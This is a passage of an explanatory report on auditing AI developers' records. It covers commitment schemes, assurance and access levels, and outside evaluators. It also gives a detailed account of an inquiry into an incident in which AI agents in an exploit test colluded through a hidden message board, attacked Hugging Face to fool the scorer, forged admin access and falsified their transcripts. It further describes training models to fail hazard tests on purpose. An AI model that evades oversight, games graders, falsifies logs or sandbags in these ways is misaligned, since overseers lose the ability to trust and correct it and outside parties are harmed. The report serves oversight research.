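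Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that saves money by rejecting claims. The insurer puts the audit cases into its training data with the right answers, and surrounds them with similar cases marked "reject". A model honestly trained on this data gets the audit cases right and rejects almost everyone else. In one of their experiments, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new cases of the same kind. The proof of the audit score was valid because the committed model did get that score.

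Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reliably expose the trick. Luck and colleagues judged six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable. Their main experiments used decision trees, which are far simpler than language models, and they call their neural network results preliminary. But the insurer's trick requires only a model that can learn to treat particular cases differently, which large neural networks do easily.

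For a hazard test, the developer would do the reverse and train the model to fail the known tasks while keeping the dangerous ability. In the running example, the developer listed the 100 tasks in its document of 1 March, so it could have trained build 7 to fail them before committing to anything. If a randomness beacon chose the 100 tasks from a pool of 1,000, a developer that knew the whole pool could still train the model to fail all 1,000.

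Luck and colleagues address this by having the company commit to the model before the auditor draws new test cases. The company proves the result only after that. The developer in the example should therefore deposit the hash of build 7's weights before an outsider writes or reveals the tasks. It can still fix the pass mark, the grading rules and the number of attempts on 1 March.

The number of test cases also limits what a certificate can show. Write *n* for the number of cases and δ for the gap between the model's score on them and its true rate on all cases of that kind. Luck and colleagues use a standard bound under which the probability of a gap larger than δ is at most

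2*e*^(−2*n*δ²).

With 10,000 new cases, the probability of a gap of more than two percentage points is below 0.1%. With 100 tasks, the same bound only limits the probability of a gap of nearly 14 points or more to 5%. The bound holds for any model, so it gives a wider range than the 10% to 24% calculated earlier for a score of 17%.

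## Setting the terms for an outside auditor

A valid proof covers only the run that the developer chose to prove. Suppose the cloud provider billed the developer for four large jobs in April, but the log contains only one test. A program can report the mismatch, but a person has to ask the engineer who started the other three jobs what they were for, and judge the answer. That person must come from outside the developer's trust domain and have something the developer cannot take back, such as a copy of the log, a key, or a contractual right to enter the building and question staff.

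### How financial auditors treat a client's own records

Financial auditors have always had this problem, because the company they examine also keeps the books. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, addresses it in two standards. AS 1105, which covers audit evidence in general, treats evidence from a knowledgeable outsider as more reliable than the company's own, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else. An auditor who relies on a list the company produced, such as its unpaid invoices, must test either the list's accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them. The auditor must also judge whether the list is precise and detailed enough for the purpose.

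For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, AS 1105 has an extra rule for electronic information that the company received from an outside source and gave to the auditor, such as a bank's data file. The auditor has to find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either whether the company changed it or the controls meant to prevent changes.

AS 2310 covers *confirmation*, in which the auditor asks a third party, such as a bank, to state directly what it holds for the company. The current version applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The auditor has to choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies, so that the company has little chance to interfere. For cash held by others and money owed by customers, the auditor normally has to seek confirmation or look directly at the third party's own records. Requesting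 a reply only if the figures are wrong is not enough by itself, since the lack of a reply may mean that nobody read the request.

| Rule for financial auditors | The same rule for an AI log |
|---|---|
| Test whether the company's list is accurate and complete | Trace outside records into the log to find missing runs, and trace logged runs back to outside records to find invented ones |
| Judge whether the information is precise enough | Reject an entry that says only "test passed"; require the hash of the weights, the seeds and the start time |
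| Check whether the company altered outside information before passing it on | Treat a cloud bill from the developer's files as the developer's document until the provider confirms it |
| Choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies | Pick the log roots to check, and ask the witnesses for them from the auditor's own equipment |
| Do not treat silence as agreement | Ask each witness for the last root it signed, even if it has never complained |

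Testing controls works less well for AI logs than for invoices. Several employees would have to cooperate to defeat the controls over invoices, but in the running example, one employee with full access to the log server could rewrite and re-sign every entry. An auditor should rely only on controls that the developer's own administrators cannot override, and few controls are that strong unless an outsider holds part of them.

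Financial auditors also have power beyond what the standards give them, because they can decline to give an opinion if they cannot get enough evidence, and a US listed company needs that opinion for its annual accounts. An AI developer that turns its auditor away may lose nothing except a favourable report, so the contract has to penalise refusal.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can do very different amounts of work and both report that a developer met its limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

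| Level | Access | Resistance to deception | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Enough to assess mainly one system | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and a view of the whole company | The auditor relies less on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
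| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes | The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The deepest | The auditor can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

The six claims in the running example need different levels. An outside timestamp proves that the limit existed on 1 March, and an auditor at AAL-1 can check it as well as anyone. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the schedule of computing jobs and interview the testers, which could uncover the three unlogged runs. Ruling out a secret run anywhere in the company would take something close to AAL-4. The audit report should grade each claim separately, because a developer can have excellent evidence for the date of its limit but weak evidence that it ran the test only once.

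Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. A finding about build 7 would lapse if the developer trained the model further, even if the developer still called it build 7.

### How much an evaluator may see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower ranking that covers outside testers' access to a model. Its three levels combine access to the model with information about it.

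| Level | What the evaluator can do | Information from the company | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also see all of the model's internal activity and train it further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

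More access mainly helps evaluators avoid missing a dangerous ability. A tester with AL1 access may not know whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because it refused. If the tester can train the model further, they can remove the refusals and try again.

Time matters as much as access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the time evaluators get before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The developer in the example promised two weeks of work by three testers, which no outsider could repeat in less than a week.

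Even with AL3, an evaluator cannot be sure which model they are testing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies prevent theft by offering deep access through an interface that does not expose the weights, but then the evaluator cannot hash them. The contract should therefore let the auditor watch the developer hash the weights file, using a program the auditor brought, and load it. It should also require the developer to keep build 7 available after newer models replace it, so that other evaluators can repeat the test.

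### Internal auditors

A developer could also employ its own auditors, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Internal auditors examine a company's risk management and controls, and report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check. They are common in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Unlike most outsiders, they can work at the company all year and, in principle, see everything.

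Gomez and colleagues divide auditing into three layers. Auditors can examine the model, for example whether a test of dangerous capability measures what it should. They can also examine the systems around the model, including whether the logs capture the relevant activity, and governance, such as who may approve a release or override a safety decision. Findings about models go out of date fastest and cost the most to produce, while findings about governance last longest. In the running example, an auditor of systems would look for ways to run the hazard test without creating a log entry.

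The company can employ these auditors itself, hire an outside firm, or combine an internal head of audit with outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in the combination, because the internal head can decide which specialists see the most sensitive material. They acknowledge that an in-house team raises more doubts about independence, and that audits conflict with fast release schedules. They also cite earlier work on how hard it is to preserve independence in a company led by its founder.

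Internal auditors can protect the board from a testing team that hides bad runs, but they are inside the operator's trust domain, so they cannot protect the public if the board agrees to hide those runs. If the founder controls the board, they report to the person who may most want the release. They can make their work more useful to outsiders by sending the outside auditor the hash of each report on the day they finish it. If the board later produces a softer version, its hash will not match.

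### Terms to settle before the auditor arrives

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with staff-like access. The letter is a useful baseline for most of the terms below, but it does not cover hashes or keys.

The auditor should choose the data. A contract that lists particular systems can miss some, because a list written in March will omit a computing cluster that the developer opens in April. A safer wording covers every system able to run build 7 and the records of who used it. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should be able to set their own criteria instead of only checking the company's. The auditor in the example cannot replace the 20% limit after the test, but should be free to write that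 20% was too high.

The auditor should also search the systems directly, because an employee who runs the searches can leave rows out of the results. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for access to the same systems, data and tools that a company's senior risk staff can use, and for candid one-to-one conversations with employees. Those conversations may be the quickest way to learn about an unlogged test, since a tester may mention it when no manager is in the room. The developer can watch the auditor's searches and learn what the auditor suspects, so the auditor should have a witness record the log's current root before looking for deleted runs.

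A company that pays its auditor can threaten to hire a more lenient one next year. The letter rules out payment that depends on the findings, ownership of the evaluator by an AI company, and other significant business between the two. It also calls for funding that continues even if the findings are unfavorable, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. At a minimum, the developer could pay the whole fee to a third party before the audit starts and give up any right to withhold it.

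Redaction needs limits on its grounds and duration. Under the letter, a company could remove text only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only for a limited time. To assure readers that nobody rewrites the full report before its release, the auditor can publish a salted hash of the unredacted report on the day it is finished. Hashing each paragraph separately, with its own salt, and publishing the Merkle root would work better, because if the developer removed a paragraph, readers could still confirm that the others were original and see where the gap was.

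The parties also have to decide who holds evidence in *escrow*, where a third party keeps it and releases it only under agreed conditions. Log roots reveal almost nothing, so the auditor, a regulator and a university could all hold them. The entries are sensitive, so the developer can give the auditor an encrypted copy every day and give the keys to an escrow agent such as a law firm. The agent would release a key if the developer agreed, if a court ordered it, or if the developer failed to produce an entry within, say, ten days of a request. The auditor could then read the entry even if the developer had lost its own copy.

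A dishonest developer might deposit an encrypted file of nonsense, so the auditor should ask the agent to open a few random entries soon after each deposit and compare them with the witnessed root. If a tenth of the entries were unreadable, 30 random draws would very probably include at least one. This test requires a separate key for each entry, as in Agent Flight Recorder, but the agent must hold those keys and not depend on the developer's master key.

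Finally, if the developer refuses requests, the contract should let the auditor publish the number and kind of refusals and mark as undecided any claim that depended on the missing records. The parties should also announce the report's due date. If the report is due on 15 May and nothing appears, outsiders will know to ask why, even if a confidentiality agreement prevents the auditor from explaining. The developer should have a fair chance to correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but with a deadline so that it can't use corrections to delay the report.

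### METR's arrangements with Anthropic

Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. For comparison, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on equipment that Anthropic supplied, and that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

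METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026. Under the terms of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. A reader who learns that a conclusion depends on a redacted passage cannot check it, but knows that the published reasons are incomplete. These terms are weaker than the open letter's, which would limit the grounds for redaction and make each redaction temporary.

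For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, apart from what the report noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted original and publicly assessed Anthropic's redactions, including their scope and the reasons for them. Readers learn more from this than from a statement that redactions exist, because somebody outside the company has compared the two versions.

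The terms did not prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In the November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and a large amount of other non-public data. The disagreement is encouraging evidence of editorial freedom, although a finding that the models were dangerous would have been a harder test of it.

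METR's assessments have a different purpose from an audit of dated criteria. Its proposal for the industry, listed on its home page, is about keeping the public better informed of the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. An evaluator can do this by forming an expert judgement from many sources. To prove that a limit was set before a score was recorded, the evaluator needs records from specific days, preferably ones sent outside the company at the time. METR staff who arrived in October could read Anthropic's logs from March but could not have seen them being written.

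METR has also agreed to investigate incidents involving Anthropic's agents, and in July it set out a plan for such inquiries. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause. METR expects a narrower inquiry to establish basic facts first, and a full one to take weeks or months. On 5 December, METR's home page featured its report on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident but no report on the Anthropic incidents.

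### Objections to outside auditors

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. This criticism is correct about access but applies less to evidence the developer has already handed over. A developer that ends the contract on 20 April cannot recover the roots, receipts and encrypted entries it provided in March. No contract can make a developer sign it, though pledges such as the White House accord add some pressure. Developers can also deliver less than they pledged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors in November but finds that they fall short of the employee-level access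 its chief executive had promised.

Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. AI companies also give METR access to their models and tokens (usage credits) for its research. METR has other income, and says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long warned about AI.

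The AI Evaluator Forum recommends using several organisations with different expertise and letting them publish their disagreements. An auditor's bias matters more when readers have to take the auditor's word, for example about what the testers said in interviews or whether an explanation for three missing runs was believable. It matters less for timestamps and witnesses' signatures, because anyone can repeat those checks and even a biased auditor has little room to misreport them.

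According to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), a more basic problem is that AI companies rarely make structured safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting with specific safety claims by the developer, which evaluators would verify or falsify before publishing the results. Cotra's objection applies much less to the claim in the running example, which names a limit, a model, a test and two dates. An auditor can check all of those without knowing how to measure the risk of losing control, but a pass would then provide correspondingly little evidence about that risk.

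Developers reasonably worry about exposing secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can work out a model's size and design from the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. An evaluator who visits several companies might also unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and records of every file a visitor opens. An auditor in a box could search the most sensitive transcripts. Checking dates and the order of log entries requires only hashes and a few short documents, so secrecy is a poor reason to refuse that part of the audit.

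Giving evaluators sensitive data also creates new targets for thieves. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credits (METR, 2026). In May, METR saw attackers systematically probing its systems. They tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

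Keeping everything on the developer's premises and equipment helps prevent leaks, but it also gives the developer more control over what the auditor sees. The auditor can reduce this conflict by working in two places. Weights and transcripts stay in the developer's building, and the auditor reads them there. The auditor checks timestamps, witness signatures and cloud bills elsewhere, on equipment the developer has never touched, and carries only hashes and short notes between the two places.

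There are also few qualified auditors. Gyges considers METR understaffed for the job, and six people cannot read everything that a company of Anthropic's size produces. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, forming teams from several organisations, and creating a body modelled on the PCAOB to audit the auditors. Developers are also short of people to set up secure access and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms to reduce negotiation and having one employee coordinate each evaluation. Much of the routine work needs no expert, since witnesses and timestamp authorities run automatically.

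Audits may also be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would coincide with fewer than one release in three. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate urgent findings. Quarterly reporting would produce roughly one report per major model.

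The developer in the example left three weeks between the test on 10 April and the announcement on 1 May. An auditor who already held the March roots could check the dates, the order and the version of the log in a day or two, and spend the rest of the three weeks comparing the log with the cloud bill. If the bill showed three unexplained jobs on 28 April, the three days left before the announcement would not be enough to investigate them. The contract should specify whether the developer would then delay the release or go ahead with a public statement that the auditor could not confirm how many times the developer ran the test.

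## Working from records the company supplies: the OpenAI and Hugging Face inquiry

Few outside auditors get terms that strong. In the summer of 2026, three researchers investigated a serious incident at OpenAI. They worked on the company's premises from records it had selected, and used one of OpenAI's models to read them. They published a detailed account of what they could and could not check, so the case helps show how much an auditor can establish this way.

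In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether they can exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found they could leave messages in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and used it as a message board to look for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI states in its technical report that on 20 July it found evidence of its own agents' involvement, and it told the public the next day.

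### Seven questions and a fixed period

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an inquiry by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. The two sides settled on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour.

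OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records it supplied date from 7 July or later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a new installation of Artifactory that lacked the messages agents had left on an earlier board. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from the days before the switch. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it preserved the old installation's storage, so the earlier messages may still exist, but the investigators did not report seeing them.

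The agreement also left out everything after 13 July, including the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. It excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI responded. The investigators found no agent that had managed to change past entries in its transcript, but because of the cutoff they looked only at the days before the agents gained their greatest powers.

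### How OpenAI chose the transcripts

A transcript records one agent's reasoning, its actions and the results. The investigators visited three times, for six days in total, and received more records as they went.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | Message-board records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | By signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems | About 150,000 entries, then a copy of 1.2 million, late on the last day |
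| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The same | The same copy |
| 15–16 August | 1,196, partly overlapping with the first set | By searching ExploitGym transcripts from 7–13 July for the board's name | The same copy |

The first selection could include only activity that matched what OpenAI already knew about the attack. If the agents had also broken in by a route OpenAI had not noticed, the selection might not have included the transcripts that showed it.

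The investigators tested this on their second visit by drawing 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of these to an author in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

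On 3 August, the investigators had offered OpenAI a choice between supplying much broader records and continuing with the existing ones, as long as the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue because collecting the broader records would take much longer. After the test showed how large the gaps were, OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied the 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a search similar to one they had proposed. A simple search is easier to check than a selection based on many signs of a break-in, but OpenAI ran it, so the investigators still depended on the company to hand over every match.

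### A message board that the agents could alter

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. The relevant part of Artifactory held about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million had names starting with the letters that agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments of files, and the investigators reassembled them into more than 70,000 messages and files. They examined the other 18.8 million entries only with an OpenAI researcher's help and found nothing there that looked like deliberate communication.

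Someone could have changed the board before OpenAI copied it. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report shows that agents forged administrator access to Artifactory on the morning of 13 July, a week before the copy. By 19 July, agents also had administrator rights on the cluster of machines that ran Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never succeed, and thought the agents had little reason to do so. They considered it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but they had no transcripts from 14 to 19 July and could not rule it out.

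The agents had protected a few of the messages by signing them. Several began doing so on 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published public keys and signed 429 messages, fewer than 1% of the non-file messages on the board. The signatures would expose edits to those messages but not deletions. They show that the same key signed a set of messages, but not which agent held the key.

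### Reconstructing the time of each action

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not recover them with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a website's reply, and spread the steps between two such moments evenly. If the agent saw *t*₁ at step *n*₁ and *t*₂ at step *n*₂, the estimated time of step *n* is

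*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*n* − *n*₁) / (*n*₂ − *n*₁).

Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:10 at step 240. The formula dates step 230 to 10:07:30. But if the first of those 40 steps took nine minutes and the other 39 split the remaining minute evenly, step 230 happened at about 10:09:45.

The investigators measured such errors by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two, which they did about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. This test over-represents stretches where agents saw the time often, so the investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were moments when an agent had seen the time, and the investigators' times for these matched OpenAI's to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between such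 moments, and the estimates for them were within a few minutes.

Ten is a small sample. If a tenth of all estimates were hours off, ten random checks would miss every bad one about 35% of the time. The exact times also came from OpenAI, so the comparison could not have exposed an error in OpenAI's own records.

The reconstructed times are accurate enough to establish the main sequence of events, in which agents found Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, attacked in large numbers on 11 July and mostly stopped early on 12 July. They are often not accurate enough to show which of two agents did something first. For instance, three agents appear to have falsified parts of their transcripts before another agent announced the method that most later copied, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that wrong timestamps may explain this.

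Hugging Face's records provide better evidence of when the attack ended because OpenAI did not control them. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access that day.

### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

On the third visit, the investigators repeated their completeness test with about 1,300 transcripts from both sets combined. They randomly selected 100 messages dated 7 to 13 July, excluding files, and told an AI analyst to search for the action that had written each one.

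| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent, or an agent whose script probably sent the message, but not the action | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

These counts come from the text of the report's appendix. A more detailed table in the appendix lists seven messages in the middle group, which brings the total to 101. The difference is too small to change the conclusion.

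The investigators concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. But some transcripts broke off early, and others lost recent entries when an agent's *container*, its isolated computing environment, was reset to an earlier state. They therefore estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity. Their sample had 93 successes in 100 draws, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%. A separate calculation suggested that the resets had erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board, which is consistent with the sample. OpenAI redacted part of that calculation, so outsiders can't repeat it.

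The sample was useful because it came from the message board, a separate record from the transcripts. If OpenAI had left out an agent's transcript, the agent's messages would still have been on the board, with no transcript to match them. But if someone had removed both the transcript and the messages, the test would have found no gap.

The test would also have missed agents that communicated only outside the copied part of Artifactory. OpenAI estimated that this part held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory. The investigators' understanding was consistent with that estimate, but they did not examine it carefully. They also found evidence that agents had shared files through outside services, though probably much less often.

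### False entries in genuine transcripts

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. But the agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or over 7%. These entries show a command or a result that differs from what happened. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see whether they had found their answers in the permitted way, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

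All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. But their first search for deception missed them, and even the later search missed some, including those by the agent that had founded the board. A large and skilful falsification might leave no evidence. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely, because they would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate skill as well. As in the *Hearsay* experiment, a hash chain would not have exposed any of these entries.

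OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts it gave the investigators. The graders and monitors may read a different record, or OpenAI may have meant only that no agent changed past entries. If neither is true, the statement is wrong. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. An auditor could largely settle this by asking for the log the monitors read and comparing it with the 96 transcripts.

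The answer matters because OpenAI is expanding its use of monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The falsified entries don't necessarily contradict this claim. The investigators found no agents that tried to disguise their reasoning, and the steps an agent took to prepare a false entry remained visible in its transcript. A monitor that read the whole transcript could have noticed those steps, but the false entries could have fooled one that read only the later commands and results.

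### OpenAI's model as the analyst

Many of the transcripts were millions of word fragments long, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free usage and raised the speed limit from 40 million to 400 million word fragments a minute. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check or even read in full.

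About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators worried that the AI analyst might be too lenient towards other agents, and found some evidence of this. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

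The analysts also made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not catch any deliberate lies, but they were not confident they would have noticed one. They expected that other errors remained, but said they could not have completed the inquiry in the time available without AI.

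A second model from another developer would have been a useful check, because it would be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's biases. OpenAI could have run one with public weights on its own machines, without sending the transcripts outside the company. The investigators could also have mixed in some transcripts with known violations to measure how many the analyst missed. A miss rate of 4 in 20, for example, would have given them a rough idea of how far to trust a finding that a behaviour was rare.

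The investigators could not use the model that had powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking the model away was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning any of the model's transcripts to see whether it would give the same answers, and from running experiments on why the agents had behaved as they did. OpenAI could have kept a copy for supervised tests on a machine with no network connection.

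### Who controlled the report

OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction, and a statement at the front of the report says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some details of the main model's training and use.

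OpenAI sent several rounds of comments on the drafts. The investigators made corrections in response and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. They acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the free usage.

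Critics argued that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent. OpenAI had decided which days, questions and records the investigators could examine. It could also redact their report and refuse to invite them next time. Some critics wanted a law requiring AI companies, after serious incidents, to admit investigators with powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Others objected that the main reader of the evidence should not be an AI model from the same company, let alone one that had taken part in the attack.

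Wijk and colleagues had already disclosed most of these limits in their report. They also pointed out that OpenAI had answered their questions openly, gave them more data when asked, and brought them in while its own investigation was still under way. They called the inquiry an excellent precedent. OpenAI calls it an "independent review" in its technical report but does not discuss the terms critics objected to.

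The critics are right that OpenAI controlled the evidence. If it had not invited the investigators back for a third visit, they would have had to publish conclusions based on about 30% of the activity. But they had found that gap themselves and described it in their draft. They also published findings that are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement about its logs, which suggests that they had real freedom in their conclusions.

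### The six claims applied to OpenAI's records

The table applies the six claims from the example of the 20% limit to the records in this inquiry.

| Claim | What the evidence supported | What rested on OpenAI's word | What would have settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records existed by a certain time | The investigators had the copy of the board by 31 July | That OpenAI made the copy on 20 July | An outside timestamp on the copy's hash that day |
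| Nobody made them later and backdated them | Hugging Face's dates for the attack fit the transcripts | The start and end times of transcripts, and the 20 exact times | Hourly anchors during the test |
| The events happened in the stated order | The main stages of the attack, usually to within minutes | The order of steps within each transcript | One log of all the agents' actions, with outside witnesses |
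| There is only one version | Very little, since both sets of transcripts came from OpenAI | That the transcripts were complete originals | Witnesses' signatures on the log's roots in July |
| Nothing is missing | A bit over 90% of activity on the main board from 7 to 13 July | That the search returned every match, and that nothing critical was missing from before 7 July | Numbered receipts held by an outside recorder |
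| The records describe what really ran | Most entries seemed genuine, but over 7% of transcripts contained false ones | Which model produced each transcript | A recorder that the agents could not reach, and a sealed copy of the main model for reruns |

The inquiry's best evidence was on completeness, because the investigators could compare two separate records. It produced the least evidence on whether there was only one version of the records. A company that wanted to deceive the investigators could have edited the transcripts before their first visit, and they had no hashes from July to check the transcripts against.

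OpenAI could have timestamped the hash of the copied board on 20 July for free in a few seconds. Hourly anchors would also have made it possible to detect changes made to older messages after the agents gained administrator rights. A forward-secure log, which destroys old keys so that an intruder cannot forge earlier entries, would have suited this case particularly well because the agents gained control only partway through.

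OpenAI would have had to keep the recorder's keys away from the machines the agents could reach. According to OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets on 19 July, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

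## What laws and official commitments require of records

None of the main laws and official pledges on AI safety would have required OpenAI to timestamp its copy of the agents' message board. They do require developers to record some things, publish some of them and send others to a public authority. How much this helps a verifier depends on what the company must record, who sets the time, who outside the company holds a copy, who checks the record, and what the penalty for a false record can be. The table covers these points for five AI instruments and, for comparison, a US rule on stockbrokers' records.

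| Instrument | What the company must record | Who sets the time | Who outside holds a copy | Who checks | Cost of falsifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logs of high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Events while the system is in use | The company's own system | Sometimes the customer; regulators on request | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading a regulator |
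| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework, its changes, evaluations, a report on each model | The company, though the AI Office can note when it received them | The AI Office, if it saves what it is shown | The company's own assurance staff, outside evaluators, the AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
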